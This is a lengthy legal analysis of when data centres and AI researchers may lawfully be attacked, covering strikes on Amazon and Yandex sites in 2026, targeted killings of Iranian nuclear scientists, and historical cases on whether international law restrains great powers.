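On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, setting fire to the buildings and cutting their power. Firefighting did further damage. A drone soon damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counts all three as deliberate targets, but Klonowska and Schmitt thought Iran might have been aiming at something near the Bahrain site.

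People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the sites were still not working normally on 11 March. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, reports that later attacks did more damage in Bahrain and that Amazon expected full repairs to take months. Georgia Tech reports that Iranian state media announced on 31 March that Iran would also target Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies.

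Iran's enemies attacked data centres too. American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March, according to Moffet and Travers in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit one belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah.

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had struck the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker has to establish a site's role before striking it. They think it more likely that Iran suspected the American armed forces were using the buildings.

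Iran had some reason to suspect that Amazon's data centres in the Gulf served the American armed forces. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) describes how those forces buy cloud computing from Amazon and reportedly used AI systems to help find and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. Even with such a contract, an Amazon building is a lawful target only if the building itself serves the armed forces or is certain to do so later. American rules normally require contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on military premises. The armed forces might still have run AI systems in the Gulf to avoid the delays that distance causes, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

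Klonowska and Schmitt therefore concluded that the strikes were unlawful if no armed forces were using the data centres or were almost certain to use them. Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes. The strikes look unlawful on the public record, because Iran has produced no evidence to overcome the presumption that the buildings were civilian. A war crimes charge would also depend on what the Iranian commanders knew and intended.

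### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

In the autumn of 2026 Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centres. Russian forces first struck data centres belonging to eight Ukrainian companies, according to YAC News' *Drone strikes hit three Yandex data centres in four days* (2026). Ukrainian drones then attacked three belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* dates these attacks to 8 October in Sasovo, 9 October in Kaluga and 11 October in the Vladimir region.

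The attacks shut down two of the sites, crippled the third and disrupted more than 80 services. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and Oxford, found that the outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reports that the Sasovo strike started a fire but injured nobody.

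Ukraine described its strikes as retaliation for the Russian ones. That is not a legal justification, because Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would have to show that each data centre was a military objective.

In *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, Milanovic and Schmitt (2026) examined both countries' justifications in late October. An article on the pro-Russian website ANNA News, *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России* (Коледа, 2026), reports their view that the Ukrainian strikes may have broken the law because Ukraine had not confirmed any military use of the sites. The article's headline states outright that Ukraine is violating international law, and mentions only Ukraine's strikes. The lack of confirmation supports only the more cautious claim, since Ukraine could know of a military use that it has not disclosed.

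Ukraine faced a similar question in July, when its drones hit two warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries and killed eight workers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the warehouses supplied parts for drones. If true, that would make them lawful targets. But he also presented the strikes as part of a campaign of "long-range sanctions". The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* objects that a common owner does not turn separate warehouses into one military target. Likewise, military work at Yandex's Kaluga site would not justify attacking its site in Sasovo.

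### When soldiers and civilians share a building

Lawyers call a building "dual-use" if both armed forces and civilians use it, but the term has no legal effect. Once the armed forces use part of a data centre in a way that meets both conditions for a military objective, most lawyers treat the whole building as one, however many civilian customers it has. Schmitt prefers a minority view, under which the civilian part keeps its protection if the attacker can identify and hit the military part alone. If a campus has separate buildings, only those with a military use can become targets.

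Governments disagree more about how to count damage to civilian servers in a building that is a lawful target. The United States and Israel leave such damage out of the proportionality assessment, at least if the attacker cannot hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross includes it. The table shows how the two views would apply to a data centre that runs a military AI system and also rents servers to a hospital and a bank.

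| Expected harm | American and Israeli view | Red Cross view |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian technician in the building dies | Counts | Counts |
| The explosion damages a shop next door | Counts | Counts |
| The attack destroys servers that only the hospital or bank uses | Does not count | Counts, if the attacker could identify them |
| A patient dies because the hospital loses its computer systems | Counts, if foreseeable | Counts, if foreseeable |
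| The bank's customers can't see their accounts for several days | Does not count unless it leads to physical harm | Does not count unless it leads to physical harm |

The fourth row will often be the hardest to apply. Data centre operators rarely reveal which services they host, so a commander may not know that a hospital depends on the building. The outages in Russia and the Gulf have made such effects easier to foresee, so commanders will find it harder to claim ignorance in future.

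Moffet and Travers argue that bombing a shared data centre may be indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. This is too strong if the whole building is a military objective, since the attacker is then aiming at a lawful target. Their objection is stronger as an argument about precautions. On the Red Cross view, an attacker that could disable the military servers with a cyber operation would have to do that instead of bombing the building.

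Experts also disagree about backups, which matter for AI because a company can keep copies of a model in many places. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one of several copies still offers a definite military advantage, but a small one that justifies little civilian harm. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy, in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), doubt that a server is a lawful target if the enemy has the same information elsewhere. UNIDIR, by contrast, says an attacker should assess the advantage without regard to backups. Klonowska and Schmitt's approach is the most sensible, because an attacker who ignored backups could justify heavy civilian losses for almost no military gain.

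### Whether data is an object

If data is an "object" in law, an attacker who destroys a hospital's servers must count the loss of any records stored only on them as well as the damage to the machines. Deleting civilian data can then be an unlawful attack even if the machines survive. The Tallinn Manual reports no consensus on whether data is an object. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* reports that a growing number of scholars now consider it one in at least some circumstances. Otherwise, it argues, the law would protect a will or medical file on paper but not the digital version.

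That is a strong argument for protecting records that people depend on, but calling data an object would also create new targets. The weights of a military AI model could then be a military objective in their own right, and UNIDIR raises the possibility of an attacker destroying a building to get at the data inside. The weights of a purely commercial model would be a civilian object.

The law of armed conflict probably does not apply in the corruption case, because A and B are at peace and a secret operation that breaks nothing is unlikely to start an armed conflict. If they were already at war, A might argue that it had not carried out an "attack". CCDCOE's *Military objectives* notes that lawyers disagree about operations that only manipulate data. The malware case involves physical destruction, which is clearly an attack if a conflict exists, but it is less clear that the malware would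 start one.

### A data centre that no army uses yet

B's armed forces do not use the data centre in the missile case, so it is not a military objective by present use. A would have to argue that it is one by purpose, meaning intended future use, on the ground that B's government hopes for military benefits later.

Schmitt reads this part of the definition strictly, requiring an attacker to have evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will put the building to military use. He excludes speculation, worst-case assumptions and "mere capacity for conversion to military use", because otherwise the number of possible targets would be "astronomical".

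Alcala and Nasu read it more broadly. They argue that states have long treated some civilian infrastructure, such as oil refineries, as a military objective because of its design or military potential. In their view, a contract for military use can be enough to show what the enemy intends, and so can servers whose capabilities suit a military need. But they warn against presuming that any data centre is a target, and would still require a definite military advantage.

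The table applies both readings to the first condition, an effective contribution to military action.

| What happens at B's data centre | Schmitt's reading | Alcala and Nasu's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains a general-purpose model, and B's government hopes for military benefits | Not met | Probably not met, though A could point to the computers' military potential |
| B's defence ministry signs a contract to run the model there next year | Met only if the evidence shows that it will really use this building | Probably met |
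| B's armed forces train a targeting system there | Met | Met |
| The finished targeting system runs elsewhere, and the data centre returns to commercial work | Not met, unless the armed forces will use it again | Probably not met, unless a contract or special equipment suggests further military use |

The stricter reading is better law for AI because almost any large data centre could run a military model. If that capability alone made a data centre a lawful target, A's own commercial data centres would be lawful targets as soon as the war began.

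The last row follows from Klonowska and Schmitt's point that a data centre does not become a target merely because a military model was once trained there, since destroying it would no longer interfere with that model. The armed forces must be using the data centre now or planning to use it again, for example to update the model. If the model runs elsewhere, an attacker may have a case for striking that other site.

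The United States also treats objects that support an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, such as oil exported to pay for the war, as military objectives. A might argue that a successful AI company's profits would support B's war effort. Most states and commentators reject the American position because almost every business would qualify. Even under that position, A would struggle to make this argument, because B was not fighting a war before A attacked and the unfinished model had not earned anything.

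A would also struggle to meet the second condition. It can't know whether the model will work, whether B's armed forces will adopt it, or whether this data centre will run it, so any advantage is hard to call definite. The data centre is therefore very probably a civilian object, and A's strike breaks the law of armed conflict as well as the ban on force. Officials who knowingly ordered an attack on a civilian object could be prosecuted for a war crime.

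Suppose instead that B's armed forces were about to run the model in this building to attack A's nuclear command systems. The building would then be a military objective. The expected deaths of several technicians, who would normally still be civilians, would probably not be excessive compared with stopping the attack. A would also have to consider whether patients might die when the hospitals lost service. A should use malware instead of missiles if that would work. It should also warn people to leave if it could do so without giving the company time to copy the model elsewhere.

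### The defender's duty to separate civilian and military computing

As a party to the conflict, B must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) stress in *Data Centers at War* that governments' peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face when a war starts.

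A March article suggested three ways to reduce the danger to civilians. The safest is for the armed forces to run their own data centres, as South Korea's do. When North Korea attacked one in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. Armed forces that need a commercial provider can ask for separate facilities, such as the self-contained modules that Amazon builds for the Pentagon. If they must share a building, they can at least avoid ones that also serve hospitals or banks. But the duty to take such precautions covers only what is feasible, and Israel argues that the big technology companies offer computing power that state-owned data centres can't match.

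A government can also move its data out of the country. Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, which DIESL considers one reason why Russia is now more exposed to attacks on data centres. However, storing military data abroad could expose the host country to attack. Israel reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, a country that was not fighting. UNIDIR warns that an enemy may feel compelled to strike such sites, which would spread the war.

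In the missile case, hospitals and banks rent computers in the same building as a project that B's government hopes will give it a military advantage. If B's armed forces plan to use the project's model, B should move the military work to another site or help the hospitals and banks leave. A separate military site would be easier for A to identify and bomb lawfully, so B's generals may prefer to stay among civilian customers. Even if B failed in its duty to separate them, A would have to count the harm to those customers when deciding whether to attack.

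## Killing scientists and engineers

In the engineer case, state A's agents enter state B and kill the civilian who leads the AI project. A and B are at peace, so human rights law applies, and it forbids the killing. In a war, the legality of the killing would depend on what the engineer did for B's armed forces.

### A covert killing in peacetime

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take anyone's life arbitrarily. Outside armed conflict, officials may deliberately kill only when nothing else would protect someone from an imminent threat to life. For example, a police officer may shoot a gunman who is about to fire. An engineer driving home from work poses no imminent threat, so A may not kill the engineer on the grounds that the research might lead to deaths next year.

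A might reply that its duties under the Covenant end at its own border, as the United States has long argued. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, rejects that reading. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the killing of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian officer whom two men poisoned in London in 2006. His case closely resembles the engineer's because in both, agents planned the killing of a specific person abroad. The judgment interprets a European treaty, so it would not bind the United States or China.

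Even if A won that argument, it would still have violated B's sovereignty by sending agents to kill someone there. B could also try the agents for murder if it caught them.

It is less clear whether one covert killing is a use of force. In 2018, after Russian agents attacked a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent, the British prime minister called the attack an "unlawful use of force". In 2021, after a Berlin court found that Russia had ordered the shooting of a Georgian citizen in a city park, the German foreign minister called the killing a serious breach of German law and sovereignty. The nerve agent endangered many bystanders, which may explain the stronger British language.

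The killing by A is probably also a use of force, because A's agents used a weapon against a person on B's territory and Article 2(4) sets no minimum number of deaths. But governments have rarely called a single shooting a use of force. The classification matters mainly for how B may respond. On the American view, B could defend itself with force, but on the International Court of Justice's view, one death would probably not be an armed attack that justifies doing so. A has no excuse in either case.

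### Iranian scientists killed before 2025

Attackers killed six scientists linked to Iran's nuclear weapons work before the war of June 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. Most died between 2010 and 2012, including Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari in 2010. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who later ran Iran's atomic energy organisation, narrowly survived an attack the same year. *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026), an investigation for The Washington Post and the PBS programme "Frontline", describes agents on motorcycles sticking magnetic bombs to scientists' cars in Tehran traffic. Israel did not claim responsibility. The United States condemned another killing in January 2012 and denied any part in it.

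In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of the weapons programme, outside Tehran. The European Union called the killing a criminal act, contrary to respect for human rights. The Security Council took no action.

The Algemeiner's *Is Killing Iran’s Nuclear Scientists a War Crime?* (2020), an opinion piece, defended the killing of Fakhrizadeh on the ground that he was a brigadier general in the Revolutionary Guards, not a civilian. His rank matters only if Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict. In war, an enemy may attack soldiers at almost any time, whatever their duties, but in peacetime a foreign general has the same right to life as anyone else. Israel has since said that the two countries had been in conflict for years, but this is harder to show for 2020 than for 2025, because in 2020 Iran had not yet fired missiles at Israel from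 its own territory.

### When a civilian becomes a target

If A and B were at war, A still could not deliberately attack civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", in the words of Additional Protocol I. The ICRC tried to define direct participation with a group of experts over five years. The experts could not agree on several points, so in 2009 it published its own guidance, which does not bind states. Under that guidance, an act must meet three criteria:

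- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- **Direct causation:** the act brings about the harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a specific military operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus, or link to the fighting:** the act is designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

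The table applies the criteria to three civilians in B during a war with A.

| Civilian | Threshold of harm | Direct causation | Link to the fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs an AI-guided missile for B's army | Met, if the army is likely to get the missile | Not met; design only builds up B's capacity to fight | Met |
| Researches a general-purpose model for a private company | Probably not met | Not met | Not met; the work is not designed to harm A |
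| Updates a military targeting system during operations | Met | Met if the update is part of a particular operation | Met |

On the ICRC's view, A may therefore attack only the third, and only in some cases. Suppose A has disguised its missile launchers, and the engineer adjusts the system overnight so that B's drones can recognise them in a raid at dawn. The engineer is taking part in the raid, much like the computer specialists who fly a drone by remote control, whom the ICRC counts as direct participants. An engineer who installs a routine monthly update is closer to a worker who maintains equipment at a depot, and keeps civilian protection.

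Lawyers also dispute how long the loss of protection lasts. In the ICRC's view, the engineer would regain protection once the work on the raid was over. The Pentagon's manual rejects this "revolving door" of protection for people who repeatedly take part in hostilities, so A might be allowed to attack the engineer at home between raids. The dispute would not arise if B put the engineer in uniform, because soldiers do not have civilian protection.

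Some military lawyers think the ICRC's test protects too many people. Krebsbach (2017) argues in *Totality of the Circumstances* that the test gives too much weight to humanitarian concerns and too little to military necessity.

### The killings of June 2025

Israel opened its June 2025 war on Iran with strikes on the homes of nuclear scientists. Mekhennet and colleagues report that Israeli analysts had listed the 100 most important scientists and cut the list to about a dozen. According to The Times of Israel's *Operation Narnia*, titled after the campaign's code name, Israel had selected them as targets the previous November and killed them in their beds.

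Counts of the dead differ. The Israeli military named 11 scientists. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said at least 14 were killed, according to Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security identified 19 people from Israeli and Iranian lists, but found no public evidence linking eight of them to the weapons programme. One of the eight was the wife of a targeted scientist. Another, Majid Tajan Jari, was a young AI specialist who may have died only because a building across from his home exploded.

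Many of the other victims were relatives and neighbours. The Post and the investigative outlet Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes. One strike, on a Tehran apartment building called the Professors Complex, killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby. Another hit the home of Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, an explosives expert. He was out, but the strike killed his 17-year-old son. On 24 June, the last day of the war, a second strike killed Sedighi Saber at a relative's house in northern Iran, where the family had gathered to mourn the boy. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, lists 15 dead there, including Sedighi Saber's two daughters. It calls his civilian status "contested". Israeli officials said they had tried to keep civilian casualties as low as possible.

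This time Israel said openly what it had done and why. Its Foreign Ministry set out the legal case in an August 2025 paper, reprinted in the journal JUSTICE (2026). Israel treated some of the scientists as soldiers because they belonged to Iran's armed forces. Others worked for SPND, a research organisation under Iran's Defence Ministry, and Israel argued that they were taking a direct part in hostilities. It said they were using "exceptional, necessary expertise" to develop nuclear weapons for use against Israel. Iran's government said the dead scientists were civilians and that Israel had deliberately attacked them.

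### The argument that weapons scientists are targets

Israel's wording closely follows a footnote in the ICRC's guidance. According to the footnote, the experts generally considered civilian weapons scientists protected, but some doubted this for a person whose expertise might decide a war, such as a nuclear weapons expert in the Second World War.

Michael Schmitt, who took part in those meetings, developed the argument in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), published five days after the first strikes. He accepts the three criteria but reads them more broadly than the ICRC does:

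1. A nuclear weapon harms the enemy's military operations even if nobody fires it, because the enemy has to fight more cautiously. Scientists are indispensable to building one, so their work is likely to cause that harm.
2. A scientist who knowingly works in a weapons programme is acting to help one side against the other. A scientist whose general research merely turns out to be useful is not.
3. Direct causation should depend on how critical a person's work is to the use of force, and not on counting causal steps.

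The argument depends mostly on the third step. Schmitt says participants with military experience had already rejected the one-step rule because of roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Under that rule, soldiers could not attack a bomb-maker away from the workshop, even though the bombs were about to kill them. He also quotes Hays Parks, an American government lawyer, who suggested as a rule of thumb in 1989 that the enemy may be entitled to attack someone whose government exempts them from military service because their civilian job is worth more to the war. Schmitt leans towards thinking the Israeli strikes complied with the law of armed conflict, but says he does not have enough facts to be sure.

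In reply, Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann argue in *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that scientists outside the armed forces remain civilians, that research is only indirect participation in hostilities, and that killing these scientists deliberately is a war crime. They call the American position a minority view, against an "overwhelming consensus" of experts. It is a minority view, but they overstate the consensus, since Schmitt recalls a fair degree of support for treating nuclear weapons experts differently.

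Dumont and Budelmann still have the better argument about the civilian scientists. According to Mekhennet and colleagues, neither the CIA nor Israel's Mossad believed that Iran had begun building a bomb. The CIA thought a crude device would take about six months, and Iran's supreme leader had not lifted his religious ban on nuclear weapons. Other people therefore had to make several decisions before a physicist's work could harm Israel, whereas the work of someone who makes roadside bombs is much closer to an attack.

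A test based on how critical someone's work is would also be hard to limit. The ICRC points out that an army cannot fight without money and food either, yet nobody thinks bankers and farmers are targets. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear weapons analyst, asked in Arab News whether the next step would be to kill physics students. Iran could use the same test to justify killing weapons scientists in Israel or the United States during a war.

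Israel's argument about members of the armed forces is stronger, but it has to prove membership for each person. Ten of the 11 scientists it named had university posts, but Iranian or Western reports described at least two of the 11, including Sedighi Saber, as members of the armed forces. If an armed conflict already existed, that membership would make those two lawful targets, though Israel would still have to take into account the relatives and neighbours it expected to kill with them.

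### Workers who die in a strike on a lawful target

Even if A may not attack a civilian directly, an attack on a military target that kills the civilian can be lawful. The ICRC's experts agreed that workers in an ammunition factory are civilians. An enemy may bomb the factory but may not attack the workers on their way home. It must count the workers expected to die in the bombing when it weighs civilian harm against the military advantage. The ICRC applies the same reasoning to a civilian who drives an ammunition truck far from the front.

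Governments have not always counted such workers when weighing civilian harm. The Pentagon's 2015 manual suggested that commanders could largely leave them out on the grounds that they had accepted the risk of working in a military target. A 2016 revision requires commanders to consider harm to workers who take no direct part in hostilities. According to Völkerrechtsblog, Israel reportedly regards Iran's enrichment sites as purely military and does not count harm to the people inside as civilian harm. Critics reply that a building's status does not change the status of its staff. Their view is sounder because the law has separate tests for objects and people.

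Suppose B's army runs a targeting system in a data centre that A may lawfully bomb. If 200 engineers work there by day and five by night, A must attack at night if it can do so without losing the military advantage. If A waits until morning in order to kill the engineers, it is targeting them, and the attack is unlawful unless they are directly participating in hostilities.

An apartment block does not become a military objective just because a weapons scientist lives there. If the scientist is a lawful target, A may attack that person, but it must take into account the expected harm to everyone else in the building and consider a weapon or time of attack that would spare them. A may not attack a scientist who is a protected civilian, even if few neighbours would die.

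### What differs for AI researchers

Most AI researchers work for private companies on products that anyone can buy, whereas Israel could at least point to a Defence Ministry unit. The ICRC's footnote on nuclear experts concerns the outcome of an actual armed conflict, and A and B are not fighting one. It therefore does not support an argument A might make, that B's lead engineer is comparable to those experts because superintelligence would decide any future war. Even in a war, Schmitt's second step would protect a researcher working on a general-purpose model, because it requires a targeted researcher's work to be aimed at producing or using a weapon.

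Armed forces also adopt commercial models after developers have finished building them. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude within military intelligence systems during the 2026 war on Iran. It raises the questions of whether writing code could count as direct participation in hostilities, and whether an engineer would remain a target for as long as an army used the system. On the ICRC's reading, the engineer would not remain a target, because participation depends on a specific act. A contractor who adapts the model for imminent strikes may be participating directly, but someone who helped train it for ordinary customers a year earlier is not. According to Dawn, Iran has nevertheless signalled that it regards AI companies' regional headquarters and engineering offices as valuable targets.

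AI companies employ many foreigners. If B's engineer is a citizen of state C, A has also injured C, which could demand compensation for the death. The engineer might even be A's own citizen, and A's courts might find it harder to ignore the killing of a citizen without a trial.

The same engineer may also work on safety. The person who leads a training run may be the one who would notice that the model is deceiving its testers and stop the run. If A is afraid that B will lose control of its system, killing that person could cause the accident A fears. A's intelligence services would have trouble telling who does what, since one researcher may both improve a model's abilities and test its safeguards. Under the law of war, a person must be treated as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one.

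Killing one engineer might not delay B for long either. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks Israel did lasting damage in 2025 partly because only a few people in a very secret programme knew how its parts fitted together. A company with hundreds of researchers, shared code and detailed records of its experiments would probably lose less.

### Recruitment, visas and sanctions

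A can lawfully offer the engineer a job with higher pay than B's company, a faster residence permit and relocation for the family. B might object, but the offer does not coerce it. Article 12 of the Covenant also gives people a right to leave any country, although B may restrict that right to protect national security. If A asks the engineer to bring the model weights, it is organising theft, and if it blackmails the engineer, it is using coercion rather than making an offer.

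A may also refuse the engineer a visa, freeze the engineer's assets in its banks and forbid its companies to deal with the engineer. Such measures have a poor record of making people stop. The UN Security Council sanctioned Abbasi-Davani in 2007, and he became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation four years later. The United States sanctioned several of the other scientists in 2019, and Sedighi Saber in May 2025, a month before he died.

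Visa bans can also work against recruitment. If A bars everyone who has worked at B's company, the company's best engineers have one less reason to leave. A would do better to restrict the company's access to chips while still admitting its staff.

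## Whether the law restrains great powers

A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence within a year might bomb the rival's data centre even though doing so would break the law. No court can physically stop the United States, China or Russia, and each can veto Security Council action. Scholars have long disagreed about how much the law restrains such governments.

### Four accounts of what the law does

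Realists think powerful states obey international law when it suits them and ignore it otherwise. The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner defended a version of this view in 2005. Andrew Guzman replied in 2008 that breaking the law harms a state even without a world police force, because other states trust it less, stop keeping their own promises to it, or retaliate.

Abram Chayes, the State Department's chief lawyer during the Cuban Missile Crisis, argued that the law affects which options officials take seriously, even if it never decides the matter alone. Ian Hurd, a political scientist, argued in 2017 that the law can make war easier. Since the UN Charter permits self-defence, a government gains some legitimacy by describing its war as self-defence.

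All four could be partly right, but they predict different things.

| Account | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The law follows power | Leaders decide first, ask lawyers for a justification afterwards, and would have acted the same way without one |
| Breaking the law has costs | Other governments withhold help or impose penalties because an act is illegal, and leaders change their plans to avoid this |
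| The law shapes the options | Officials drop or alter a plan for legal reasons before the leader chooses |
| The law supplies a vocabulary for force | Governments win support by using legal terms, and stretch the terms to fit what they want to do |

The fact that a state did not attack is weak evidence alone that the law restrained it, because the state may have feared retaliation or never wanted to attack. Records of what officials said to each other in private are much better evidence.

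### The Cuban "quarantine", 1962

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed nuclear missile bases that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy's advisers soon narrowed the choice to an air strike or a naval blockade. Kennedy announced a blockade, which he called a "quarantine", and six days later the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

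American lawyers had been considering a blockade since Kennedy's first week in office. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority of the President to Blockade Cuba* (1961) concluded that one would be lawful as part of a war and "conceivably" as a defensive measure. Chayes was more doubtful in September 1962, before anyone had found the missiles. *Towards 'world support' and 'the ultimate judgment of history'* (Colman, 2019), a history based on American and British files, reports that he warned that the United States and Cuba were not at war. He thought the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body, could support a blockade but might also need the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union would veto.

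Chayes was abroad when the crisis began, so the work fell to his deputy, Leonard Meeker. Robert Bauer, a former White House counsel to President Barack Obama, found in *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis* (2018) that Meeker had less than a day to write his analysis. By then Kennedy's advisers had decided that the United States would act, and Kennedy had said he did not want to declare war. Meeker understood that his job was to find a legal basis for a blockade without such a declaration.

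Meeker's minutes of the 19 October meeting, published by Teaching American History as *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), show that officials were divided. Nicholas Katzenbach of the Justice Department thought self-defence was a sufficient justification. Meeker disagreed, because the missiles were not an armed attack. He said that a quarantine would be a use of force, but that the OAS could recommend it under a regional defence treaty. He told Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, that a blockade would be legal only with the OAS's support. Kennedy replied, "That's all political; it's not legal."

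The OAS voted unanimously for the quarantine. But Colman reports that President Kennedy had told congressional leaders that without OAS backing he would have to carry out an illegal blockade. Bauer adds that the State Department told its diplomats to use whatever pressure would win Latin American votes quickly. This is strong evidence that the law did not determine whether the United States would act.

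There is better evidence that the law affected how the United States acted in the Cuban missile crisis. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, told the advisers that Soviet leaders cared about legality, and the government sought the OAS vote partly for that reason. Officials chose the word "quarantine" to avoid suggesting a state of war, and they left self-defence out of the formal legal case. Chayes later explained that relying on self-defence would have signalled that the United States did not take the law very seriously.

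It is harder to show that the law prevented an air strike on Cuba. Robert Kennedy argued that a surprise attack would recall Pearl Harbor and go against American traditions. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wanted a measure that would give both sides time to step back. Chayes thought that moral and legal objections were hard to separate. He may be right, but this makes his theory hard to test, because he could count almost any scruple as an effect of the law.

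Just Security presents the Cuban missile crisis as an example of what international organisations can achieve by giving states a place to negotiate and act. The OAS and the UN helped, but Colman finds a consensus that Khrushchev backed down because his forces in the Caribbean were weak and he feared a catastrophic escalation. Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

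America's allies had legal doubts but mostly kept them private. British government lawyers questioned whether the blockade could be self-defence, since it seemed designed to stop a threat from becoming imminent. A's lawyers would face the same objection over B's data centre. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan asked Kennedy for the best legal case he could provide, then told Parliament that this was no time for the "niceties of international law".

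### Proposals to bomb China's nuclear sites, 1963–64 and 1969

American and Soviet leaders each considered destroying China's nuclear programme, but neither did so. In July 1963, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote in his note of the meeting that they would rather let China test a bomb, but would look closely at bombing the nuclear sites if the United States found itself fighting China for some other reason.

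The word "unprovoked" suggests that the advisers cared about having a justification. An existing war would have given them a better legal argument, but also a better political one. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who studied the declassified files, described mainly military and political reasons for holding back. State Department planners expected a Chinese bomb to change the military balance too little to justify the risks, and the United States could not be sure of finding every site. Law may have played some part, but there is little evidence of it in the record.

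In August 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear installations. He argued that the attack would remove the danger for decades and discredit Mao Zedong. Neither argument concerned the law. Moscow and Beijing began border talks that autumn. Soviet leaders may have discussed the law in private, but too few of their records are public to say. The diplomat may also have been trying only to frighten China.

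These cases suggest that A is most likely to leave B's data centre alone if A's advisers conclude that they can tolerate the result. In 1964, American planners thought a few Chinese bombs would not be decisive. Supporters of MAIM believe that superintelligence would be decisive, so A might not show B the restraint that the United States showed China.

### Legal advice on Iraq, 2003

On 7 March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the British attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, advised Prime Minister Tony Blair that a new Security Council resolution would be the safest legal course, although there was a reasonable case for invading without one. The head of the armed forces wanted a clear assurance that the war would be lawful. On 17 March, with no new resolution, Goldsmith told Parliament that the war would be lawful and did not mention his earlier doubts. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the Foreign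 Office's deputy legal adviser, resigned. An official inquiry later called the way the government had settled the legal question "far from satisfactory".

The law was an obstacle to the invasion because the armed forces needed legal clearance, but only until the attorney general changed his conclusion. Bauer observes that a resourceful lawyer can nearly always make a credible case out of unpromising material. He still sees a role for lawyers, and would let them offer the president any reasonable reading held in good faith, provided that the government publishes its legal position and explains how it reached it.

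Turkey caused the United States more practical difficulty. Its constitution ties admitting foreign troops to international legitimacy, and on 1 March 2003 its parliament failed to approve an American plan to invade Iraq from Turkish soil, so the Americans invaded from the south instead. Many members cited the lack of a UN resolution, though the war was also deeply unpopular in Turkey.

### Bases, airspace and intelligence in 2026

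The clearest recent evidence that breaking the law has consequences for great powers comes from the American and Israeli war on Iran. The United States needs British permission to launch operations from bases in Britain, and the British government refused it for the first strikes. According to Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran*, British media reported that the attorney general, Richard Hermer, had warned that Britain might become complicit in an illegal act.

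Prime Minister Keir Starmer gave Parliament a different reason for the refusal, saying that he preferred a negotiated settlement and had judged what was in Britain's national interest (Starmer 2026, *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran*). Rozenberg reports in *UK will defend its allies* that David Wolfson, the opposition's chief legal spokesman, denied that international law required the refusal. The law was therefore probably one reason for it, but perhaps not the only one.

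After Iran began attacking its Gulf neighbours, Britain let American aircraft use its bases, but only to strike missile sites that Iran had used to attack regional allies. The UK Government (2026) justified this as collective self-defence of countries that had not been involved in the war. The permission did not cover protecting Israel or American forces. This is better evidence of legal restraint than Britain's previous decision, because a government thinking only about its alliance would have had little reason to limit its permission in this way.

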